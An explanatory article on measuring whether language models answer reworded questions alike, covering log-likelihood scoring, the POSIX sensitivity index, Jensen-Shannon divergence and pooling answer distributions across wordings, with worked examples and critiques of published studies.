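# Measuring whether a language model answers similar questions alike from the log-likelihoods of its answers

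## What does it mean for a language model to answer similar questions alike?

A language model is a computer program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. A chatbot builds its replies from those probabilities, one small piece at a time. Researchers call a model consistent when it gives the same answer, or nearly the same, to questions that ask for the same thing. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) defines consistency as giving sufficiently similar responses to identical or semantically identical prompts, even if the responses are worded differently. A prompt is the whole text that the model receives, including the question and any instructions or answer options.

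A straightforward test is to ask a question in several ways and compare the answers. Comparing the model's probabilities gives more detail, because they show how much a rewording affected them even when the answer stayed the same. No single measure of this kind is standard, but the few that exist all use the same small set of quantities.

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "consistency" in a second sense, for how far a model's replies agree in meaning when the same prompt is run many times. Those replies vary because the model picks its words by random draw. Sensitivity to changes in the prompt is a separate property, which *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists as one dimension of a model's robustness, alongside resistance to deliberate attacks and to noisy input.

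### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the first token's probability given the prompt, times the second token's probability given the prompt and the first token, and so on through the last token.

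Take the question "Should I tell a white lie?" and the answer "Probably not", and suppose that each word of the answer is one token. If the model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "not" a probability of 0.5, the answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Long answers have minute probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92, and this is the log-likelihood of the answer. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens,

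$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is also the score that *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question.

Anyone who can see the token probabilities can score any answer under any prompt, even an answer the model didn't write, by running the model once over the combined text and reading off the probability of each answer token. An answer the model gave to one wording can therefore be scored under another without generating new text. Suppose the second wording is "Is it all right to tell a white lie?", and the two tokens of "Probably not" now have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The answer's probability has dropped from 0.4 to 0.3, and its log-likelihood to −1.20. This difference would be hard to detect from ten sampled replies to each wording. It can be read from the token probabilities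 because they are deterministic for a fixed prompt and, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out, have no sampling noise.

Each additional token lowers an answer's log-likelihood, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones whatever their merit. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. For "Probably not", this turns −0.92 into −0.46. But models split text into tokens differently, so two models that give every string the same probability can still have different per-token scores, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. Dividing by the number of characters avoids this problem. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* credits character-length normalisation with removing the length bias, but Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length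 often over-corrects, so that the scores favour long answers.

Length bias matters less for measuring consistency, because it arises when a researcher compares different answers. When a researcher scores one answer under two prompts, its length is the same both times, so normalisation only rescales the gap (from 0.29 to 0.14 in the white-lie example). The bias returns when a measure uses the model's probabilities for several answers of different lengths.

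Many measures need an answer distribution, which gives the model's probability for each possible answer to one prompt, with the probabilities summing to one. Researchers commonly get it by option scoring, where they fix a list of answers and read off the probability of each. If "Yes" has probability 0.4 and "No" has 0.1, the remaining 0.5 lies on strings outside the list, and dividing both probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives a distribution of 0.8 and 0.2. Often the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and the researcher scores only the letters. This avoids comparing answers of different lengths, but it also requires the model to match its choice to a label, which is an extra skill.

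Another problem is that the model assigns these probabilities to strings, not meanings, so "No" and "I wouldn't" have separate probabilities even if a reader would treat them as the same answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of evaluation, because one idea can be phrased in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising those phrasings are the models being tested. A fixed list of options avoids the problem by restricting what counts as an answer.

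### Which questions count as similar

To test consistency, a researcher needs a prompt set, which is a group of prompts with the same or closely related meanings. The strictest kind consists of paraphrases, which reword a question without changing its meaning, so any difference between the answers is hard to justify. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, give the example of asking a model whether it thinks euthanasia is morally acceptable, and then whether euthanasia is morally acceptable "in your view".

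Other prompt sets keep the question word for word and change the template, the fixed layout around it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses five templates that differ in small details, such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, also include prompts with minor spelling errors, reasoning that these don't change the intent behind the question.

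Answers to related questions can reasonably differ more than answers to paraphrases. Someone who finds euthanasia morally acceptable will often want it to be legal too, but a person can have good reasons to accept it morally and oppose legalizing it, so a model that gives that combination of answers may not be inconsistent. Different answers to two paraphrases, however, point to a fault in the model or a bad paraphrase. Moore and colleagues therefore expect less agreement across a topic than across paraphrases.

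### What hangs on the wording

Much of the interest in consistency comes from attempts to find out what values a model expresses. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models moral scenarios to find out what they would choose regardless of the exact wording. Some models were uncertain even in clear-cut cases, partly because their answers changed with the form of the question. If a model favours one action in a survey and the opposite when the survey is rephrased, we can't conclude from either result what the model values. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value at all. Safety tests have the same problem, since a model's refusal of a dangerous request provides little assurance if the model complies when the next user phrases the request differently.

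Changing only the prompt template can change results substantially. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews earlier work in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between semantically equivalent formats. Biderman and colleagues compared two common prompt styles on a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, got 50% right when the prompt left out the answer options and 72% when it listed them with letters. The older GPT-NeoX-20B did better without the options, getting 38% right compared with 27% when they were listed.

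Those models are old, and we can't infer the size of the effect in current models from them. But the pattern still appeared in Sadrieh's own experiments with four models. On average, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example, and a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. This is a reason to measure consistency question by question, since comparing average scores would miss most of that variability.

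Rewording a question does not always make a detectable difference to a model's answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two things a model protects first, for instance a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. A check with paraphrases of 262 prompts found no statistically reliable shift in four models. The paper limits this conclusion to the paraphrases it tested.

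### The same answer, the same probability, the right answer

A language model can give the same answer to every prompt in a set without assigning it the same probability each time. Even if the probabilities match, the answer may be wrong.

A model can give the same answer to similar questions with different probabilities, such as "Probably not" at 0.4 and at 0.3. Chatterjee and colleagues regard such a model as sensitive to its prompts, even if every reply is the same string. The reason for this criterion is that the shift in probability shows how close the model is to changing its answer, though it may seem too strict when users see the same reply every time. If a harmless rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, "yes" is still the most likely answer, but only narrowly.

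Correctness is separate from both. Chatterjee and colleagues note that measures based on accuracy do not distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Accuracy can also hide changes on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from four benchmarks, both in the original wording and in paraphrases checked for changes of meaning, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, both on the original wording and by majority vote over the wordings. Yet the two verdicts differed for 23% of the questions, with gains on some offsetting losses on others.

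A model can also be consistent without being accurate. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B was right 0.4% of the time, and only 5% of its prompt sets drew more than one verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted). GPT-4.1 was right on 38% of the questions, and 30% of its prompt sets were mixed. Ranked by stability alone, Qwen-2.5 7B would place above GPT-4.1. This is because a model that always declines to answer is perfectly consistent, and in a related run on part of SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B did not attempt 97% of the questions. The verdicts can also hide inconsistency, since two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect". Wu and colleagues argue that consistency may help to predict accuracy but is fundamentally an independent property, and these figures support this view.

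### Measuring spread and distance

Two quantities from information theory turn answer distributions into numbers. Entropy measures how spread out one distribution is. For answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is greatest when all answers are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. An even split between yes and no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.47 bits. High entropy means that the model spreads its probability across several answers under that one prompt. It doesn't indicate whether another prompt would produce a different distribution.

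For that comparison researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two or more distributions lie from their average. Let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be the answer distributions for $n$ prompts and let $M$ be their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_1, \dots, P_n) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k} \log \frac{p_{i,k}}{m_k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of answer $k$ under prompt $i$ and $m_k$ is its average over the prompts. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly $M$ stands in for $P_i$. The whole expression also equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones, so it isolates the spread that comes from changing the prompt.

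Some invented yes/no distributions for two prompts show how it behaves:

| First prompt (yes / no) | Second prompt (yes / no) | Same most probable answer? | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | No | 0.0003 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | No | 1 |

The model gives the same answer in the second row even though the probabilities change, and a different answer in the third even though they barely change. Counting matching answers would therefore rate the second row as more consistent, while comparing the probabilities would favor the third.

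Published values of the Jensen-Shannon divergence can be compared directly only if they are on the same scale, which depends on the base of the logarithm. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports the divergence in bits, with a maximum of 1. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses natural logarithms, with a maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, and some of its tables instead give the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

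### Three ways to build a measure

In one design, the model answers every prompt in a set, and the measure is the average change in an answer's log-likelihood when another prompt from the set replaces its own. The POSIX index of Chatterjee and colleagues works this way. Scherrer and colleagues instead average the answer distributions over the wordings of a question and examine which answers the model favours in the pooled distribution, so that no single wording determines the result. The third design keeps the distributions separate and measures the distance between them, usually with some form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Moore and colleagues do for the roughly 8,000 questions in their ValueConsistency dataset.

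## How does scoring each response under the other prompts measure agreement?

If two prompts ask for the same thing, an answer that the model gives to one should be about as probable under the other. POSIX, an index by Chatterjee and colleagues, measures how far a model departs from this. The model answers each prompt in a set, and a researcher then scores every response under every other prompt. The index is the average absolute change in log-likelihood per token. It is zero if the model's probabilities don't depend on the wording, and it has no upper limit.

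The method needs no answer key, because it compares the model only with itself. It also works on open-ended responses, where checking for identical text would penalise trivial differences in wording.

### The formula and the reason for each part

Take a prompt set $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with $L_j$ tokens. The index for the set is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{L_j} \left| \log \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)} \right| .$$

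POSIX for a whole dataset is the mean of $\psi$ over its prompt sets, so every question has the same weight.

The fraction is the response's probability under another prompt divided by its probability under its own. Chatterjee and colleagues use a ratio because they want scores to be comparable across prompt sets and models, whatever the overall scale of the probabilities. A 30-token response may have a probability of one in a billion, and the difference between two probabilities that small is always close to zero. The drawback of a ratio is that a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

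The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference between two log-likelihoods, so halving and doubling a probability are changes of equal size. The absolute value keeps a response that became more probable under a second prompt from offsetting one that became less probable. Dividing by $L_j$ gives a change per token, since a long response has more tokens whose probabilities can shift. The sum is divided by $N(N-1)$, the number of ordered pairs of different prompts. It omits each response's score under its own prompt, which would have a ratio of 1 and add nothing.

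### Three prompts and two answers

Suppose a model can answer only A or B, each a single token, and gives A a probability of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 under three wordings of a question. If it always picks the more probable answer, its responses are A, A and B. Each response has two other prompts to face, which makes six terms (with natural logarithms):

| Response | Probability under its own prompt | Scored under | Probability there | Absolute log ratio |
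|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from prompt 1 | 0.9 | prompt 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| A, from prompt 1 | 0.9 | prompt 3 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| A, from prompt 2 | 0.7 | prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| A, from prompt 2 | 0.7 | prompt 3 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| B, from prompt 3 | 0.6 | prompt 1 | 0.1 | 1.79 |
| B, from prompt 3 | 0.6 | prompt 2 | 0.3 | 0.69 |

The terms add up to 4.36, and dividing by six gives an index of 0.73. The B response accounts for only two of the six terms but 57% of the total, mostly because the model gives B so little probability under prompt 1.

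The index therefore depends on which responses the model gave, as well as on the probabilities. If A had a probability of 0.51 under prompt 3, all three responses would be A and the index would be 0.38. At 0.49, the third response would be B and the index would rise to 0.60, although the probabilities would have hardly changed.

Very small probabilities have a similar effect. If the probability of A under prompt 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the index more than doubles, to 1.55, because B now has a probability of only 0.001 there. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum, so it can't keep growing like this. Researchers who work with raw log-likelihoods sometimes set a minimum value for them. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), which maps 552 models by the probabilities they assign to the same 10,000 responses, raises the lowest 2% of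 its values to the 2nd percentile. POSIX sets no minimum, so a few extreme pairs can dominate the index for a prompt set.

### The link to Kullback-Leibler divergence

POSIX looks like an invention for the purpose, but it is close to a standard quantity. Write $P_j$ for the model's distribution over all possible responses to prompt $x_j$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from one prompt's distribution to another's is

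$$\mathrm{KL}(P_j \,\|\, P_i) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_j}\left[ \log \frac{P(y \mid x_j)}{P(y \mid x_i)} \right],$$

which is the average log ratio over responses drawn at random from $P_j$. This is the POSIX ratio upside down, and the absolute value makes the direction irrelevant. So if a researcher samples the responses, drops the absolute value and skips the division by length, each term is an unbiased one-draw estimate of a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The index would then estimate the average divergence over all ordered pairs of prompts.

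Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, estimate the same divergence with many draws. They sample a number of responses to one prompt, score each under both prompts and average the differences. They were looking for gibberish that affects a model the same way as an ordinary prompt, and in some cases they found it. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the question "What leads to the creation of new stars?" had a divergence of 16.3, while a garbled string beginning "Produ bund" had 4.4. The comparison favours the garbled string, because an algorithm had optimised it for a low divergence, whereas GPT-4 had guessed the question from 100 sample responses. Even so, it shows that a prompt's response distribution can be closer to that of a nonsense string than to that of another prompt with a similar meaning.

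When the model generates responses by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token, the log ratio doesn't estimate the divergence, because the divergence is an average over randomly drawn responses. For prompts 1 and 2 in the example, the divergence from the second to the first is 0.15, but the greedy response A gives a log ratio of −0.25, and a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. Chatterjee and colleagues do not state whether they used greedy decoding or sampling, so a reader can't tell whether their figures estimate the divergence.

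The absolute value matters even with sampling. The average of the absolute values of a set of numbers is never less than the average of the numbers themselves, so for single-token answers the expected index is at least as large as the average divergence. In the three-prompt example, the average divergence over the six pairs is 0.32, while the expected index with sampled responses is 0.73, the same to two decimals as with greedy ones. Nearly all of the difference between 0.32 and 0.73 comes from the absolute value. Like the divergence, the sampled index shows no difference between two prompts that produce identical distributions, because every log ratio is zero whichever responses are sampled. Comparing the sampled answers themselves would show mismatches due to chance.

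### What the 2024 experiment found

Chatterjee and colleagues tested a base model and an instruction-tuned version from each of four open model lines, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo. All eight models have seven or eight billion parameters. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. The prompts were about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset.

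For each question they made 20 variants with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The original and its 20 variants of one kind formed a prompt set of 21. The models generated five tokens per response on MMLU and 30 on Alpaca. Lower scores mean less sensitivity:

| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
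|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8b | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8b-chat | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B-Base | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

On multiple-choice questions, the template mattered far more than the wording. If the logarithms are natural, Llama-2-7b's score of 1.12 means that changing the template typically multiplied or divided each token's probability by about 3, while its score of 0.16 for paraphrases means a factor of about 1.2. Spelling errors had small effects on MMLU in every model except OLMo-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.53.

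On Alpaca, paraphrases had the largest effect in every model except the two OLMos. Some of that effect may be appropriate, because a paraphrase can change the question. In the poster by Chatterjee and colleagues, Llama 3 answers "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" earnestly but answers "How much do you understand Buddhism?" with a joke about knowing 0.000001%. The change of tone is odd, but the first is a yes-or-no question and the second is about degree. Their sample of generated paraphrases also turns "How much do you know about Buddhism?" into "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?", which is a request for an explanation of Buddhism, so even a perfectly consistent person would answer the two differently.

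The scores on the two datasets are also less comparable than the division by length suggests. Llama-2-7b's score of 1.12 per token on MMLU adds up to 5.6 over a full five tokens, while its score of 0.25 per token on Alpaca adds up to about 7.6 over a full 30 tokens. Paraphrasing an Alpaca request therefore changed the total log-likelihood of the model's responses more than a new template did on MMLU, although the Alpaca score is less than a quarter as high.

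Chatterjee and colleagues tested four models on MMLU with three kinds of variation, and putting one solved question in the prompt lowered sensitivity in all twelve combinations. The template score fell from 1.22 to 0.20 for Mistral-7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Second and third examples made little further difference, except for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose score fell to 1.10.

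The evidence on model size comes from two comparisons with opposite results. On MMLU prompts with a mixture of all three kinds of change, OLMo's score rose from 0.60 at one billion parameters to 1.13 at seven billion. Llama 2's score fell from 0.82 at seven billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, although its template score rose slightly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which applies a different measure to 50 open models, also attributes sensitivity to several factors together.

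On Alpaca paraphrases, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than its base model in all four model families. On MMLU templates, it was less sensitive in all but Mistral. Chatterjee and colleagues also tested templates on 2,700 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and all four results were the reverse of those on MMLU. Mistral's tuned version was less sensitive than its base (0.54 against 0.97), and the other three were more sensitive. This makes it hard to treat a model's POSIX score as a property of the model in general, rather than of the model on one dataset.

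All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the nearest evidence for later ones is about accuracy, not log-likelihoods. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no added prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and the differences for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were reliably within two percentage points. But the frontier models scored 97–99%, so their accuracy had little room to change, and their log-likelihoods could have shifted considerably without changing an answer.

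### Choice or output format?

The template scores on MMLU may be large for a reason unrelated to which option the model prefers. A multiple-choice answer needs only one letter, but the index uses five generated tokens. The other four might be a bracket, the text of the option, a line break or the start of a new question.

Those extra tokens are likely to vary because the templates use different layouts. One template separates the question, the options and the answer with double bars, another uses tabs, and others differ in whether "question" is in capitals. A base model often follows its answer with another question in the same layout. Text that fits the capitalised layout is improbable under the lower-case one, and the index counts this mismatch as sensitivity.

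An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.9 under two templates, so its choice is stable, but each of the next four tokens has a probability of 0.5 under its own template and 0.1 under the other. The log ratio for the whole response is 4 × log 5, or 6.4, and dividing by the five tokens gives a score of 1.29, which is higher than Llama-2-7b's actual score. Now suppose the layout has no effect but the probability of B falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which reverses the choice. The log ratio is then 2.2 and the score is 0.44, about a third of the score from the change in layout.

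The experiment provides some evidence that this happened. Chatterjee and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7b base model on FLAN, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, with many multiple-choice questions in varied templates. The model's template score on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23, while its paraphrase score stayed at 0.16. They suggest that training on varied templates caused the drop. A model that had learned to produce the same kind of output under every template would show this pattern even if its choices were no steadier than before. The drop after one worked example is also consistent with this, because an example shows the model what an answer should look like.

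Neither result is decisive. An example may also help the model choose more steadily, and adding one cut Llama-2-7b's paraphrase score from 0.16 to 0.035, even though the layout was constant there. To separate the two effects, a researcher could compute the index on the letter alone, rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to one. That would remove the layout from the score, though option scoring has its own errors. Until someone does this for the same models, the MMLU template scores are a safer measure of the stability of the whole output than of the choice.

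### What the validation can establish

Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index to reflect four properties and then checked whether it correlates with them. The index should be higher when the responses to a prompt set include more distinct answers, when those answers are more evenly spread, when they are less similar in meaning, and when the log-likelihood of the same response varies more between prompts. They measured similarity of meaning with a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. All four correlations were in the expected direction on both MMLU and Alpaca.

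This is a check that the index behaves as intended, and it would have been worrying if it had failed. It is weak evidence that the index measures anything beyond its own ingredients. The correlation with varying log-likelihoods is the clearest case. Chatterjee and colleagues computed it on prompt sets where every response was the same, and for such a set the formula reduces to

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)\,L} \sum_{i,j} \left| \log P(y \mid x_i) - \log P(y \mid x_j) \right| ,$$

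the average gap between the log-likelihoods, divided by the length. Comparing this with their variance means comparing two measures of the spread of the same numbers. A positive correlation was all but certain.

The other three properties are not built into the formula so directly, so the result was less predictable. Among the yes/no distributions compared earlier, the near-even pair (0.51 and 0.49) has an index of only 0.04 even though its answers differ, while the pair with matching answers (0.9 and 0.6) has an index of 0.41. The index still correlated positively with the number of distinct answers, so such narrow splits were not typical of the data.

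For three of the four plots, Chatterjee and colleagues grouped the prompt sets into bins and plotted each bin's average index, which hides how much individual sets depart from the trend. They also pooled all models and all kinds of variation. Template changes on MMLU had much higher scores than the rest, so differences between the kinds of variation could by themselves produce a good part of the trend. A more demanding test would compare the index with something outside the model's own outputs, such as people's judgments of whether the responses are inconsistent.

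### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of scorings grows with the square of the number of prompts, which Chatterjee and colleagues name as one of the main limitations of their method. A set of 21 prompts needs 21 responses, each scored under the other 20 prompts, for a total of 420 scorings. Over MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, that comes to about 5.9 million scorings for one model and one kind of variation.

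A researcher can avoid much of the computation. Identical responses need scoring only once under each prompt, which saves a lot when most responses are the same letter. For single-token answers, the number of model runs no longer grows quadratically with the number of prompts, because one run on a prompt gives the probability of every possible next token. For long responses, averaging over a random sample of the pairs would estimate the same index with some added noise.

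### An explanation from inside the model

POSIX measures how much log-likelihoods change, but not why. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause in the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the remaining layers use to compute the probabilities of the next token. Liu and Chu treat those remaining layers as a smooth function of the hidden state.

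Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\Delta h$ be the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line with the function's slope there. Applied to the log-probability of a token $y$, it gives

$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h ,$$

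where the gradient $\nabla_h$ contains the slope for each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of such a product is never greater than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, so

$$\left| \log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \right| \lesssim \left\| \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \right\| \, \left\| \Delta h \right\| .$$

For a single-token answer, the left side is one term of a POSIX sum, except that Liu and Chu usually take $y$ to be the correct answer rather than the model's own response. The difference is guaranteed to be small if prompts of equal meaning produce nearly the same hidden state, or if the model is insensitive to small differences between hidden states.

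Liu and Chu tested this on 11 models with at most four billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, $\|\Delta h\|$ rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the bound from growing. They contrast this with an image classifier they had trained, whose middle layers brought images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning.

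The argument has some gaps. A high upper bound allows a large difference in log-probability but doesn't cause one. The approximation is reliable only when $\Delta h$ is small, but the finding is that $\Delta h$ becomes large. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a common length before measuring distances, whereas $\Delta h$ is the difference between unscaled vectors. Hidden states in language models usually grow longer from layer to layer, and that alone would increase the distance between them.

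They therefore added a direct intervention. At a chosen layer, they overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the intervention. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The same pattern held in all 11 models. This confirms that the differences in wording reach the output through the hidden states, but the result is unsurprising. Copying one computation into another makes the results more alike in almost any network, and a later copy leaves less of the computation to differ.

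The starting value of 2.49 is the change in log-likelihood for a single answer token, equivalent to multiplying or dividing its probability by 12, so trailing tokens can't be the only reason log-likelihoods change. Format may still play a part. Several of the 12 templates stop after the last option, without a cue such as "Answer:", and a model may then be more likely to begin with something other than a letter. Liu and Chu found changes of similar size for a randomly chosen wrong option, which would happen if the probabilities of all the letters rose and fell together or if probability moved from one letter to another.

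Liu and Chu's results differ from those of Chatterjee and colleagues on which rewordings have the greatest effect. On Alpaca, typing errors moved the hidden states further than paraphrases did, but most of the POSIX scores were higher for paraphrases than for spelling errors. This is probably because the edits differed in size. Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced one to three words, while GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote whole questions for POSIX. A ranking of typos against paraphrases means little without the amount of text that each one changed. Liu and Chu also compare replacing words in a template with rearranging it, but their main text and appendix contradict each other on which has the greater effect.

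Their last analysis measures how much of the variation in a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, comes from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of the 11 models. But only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a template that raised the logits of all four option letters by the same amount would add to the variation without changing the model's choice between them.

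## What is learned by pooling answer probabilities across wordings?

A researcher can find the answer a model favours overall by averaging its answer distributions across all the wordings of a question. POSIX doesn't identify this answer; it measures how far the model's probabilities move between prompts. The pooled distribution gives the chance of each answer when someone picks a wording at random. Its entropy is exactly the sum of the model's uncertainty under a fixed wording and the disagreement between wordings. Scherrer and colleagues developed this method for their survey of moral choices.

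### From strings to choices

Each question in the survey describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street, and can either slow down and wait or accelerate. A model can express the first choice as "A", "(A)" or "I slow down". Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the probability of an action $a$ as a sum over every string that expresses it:

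$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C(a)} P(s \mid x),$$

where $C(a)$ is the set of those strings. If "A" has probability 0.5, "(A)" has 0.2 and "I slow down" has 0.1, the action has 0.8. A researcher who scored only the bare letter would record 0.5.

There are too many strings to list, because their number grows exponentially with length, so the survey estimated the sum by sampling five or ten replies to each form of a question and counting how many expressed each action. To decide which action a reply expressed, Scherrer and colleagues used fixed rules, checking first for the exact answer requested, then for common variants, then for matching word stems. They dropped replies that fitted neither action, and if a form had no valid replies, they set each action's probability for that form to 0.5.

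That last rule treats a refusal as an even split. Suppose a model always picks the same action under five forms and refuses under the sixth. Scoring that refusal as 0.5 gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.25 bits across the six forms, although the model never chose the other action.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Here the question forms are the prompts in the formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ under form $i$, and the average distribution $M$, with entries $m_k$, is the pool. Scherrer and colleagues compute the pool's entropy $H(M)$, the average entropy of the separate distributions, and a question-form consistency score, which is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between those distributions.

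With equal weights, the divergence is the entropy of the pool minus the average entropy. To see why, write the logarithm of the ratio in its formula as a difference:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k} \log p_{i,k} \; - \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{i,k} \right) \log m_k .$$

The first term is the average entropy with a minus sign. The bracket in the second term is $m_k$, so that term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the pool. Rearranging,

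$$H(M) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i) + \mathrm{JSD}(P_1, \dots, P_n).$$

Since the divergence is never negative, pooling can make a model look less certain than it is on average across the wordings, but never more certain.

Three invented models show why the split is useful. Each chooses between two actions, and each has a pooled probability of 0.5:

| Probability of the first action | Pooled entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Divergence | Consistency |
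|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 under every wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 under half the wordings, 0 under the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 under half the wordings, 0.15 under the rest | 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

All three models look undecided from the pool alone, but the one in the second row gives one answer with certainty under each wording, and the wording determines which. A model can produce this pattern just by always choosing the option listed first. If half the wordings list the actions in the opposite order, those choices cancel out and the pool is 0.5. That is a fair result for a model with no preference between the actions, and the divergence of 1 bit shows that it comes from opposite answers to different wordings.

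The model in the first row has perfect consistency, even though it gives each answer equal probability, because its probabilities are the same for every wording. A high consistency score is therefore informative only when the average entropy is low.

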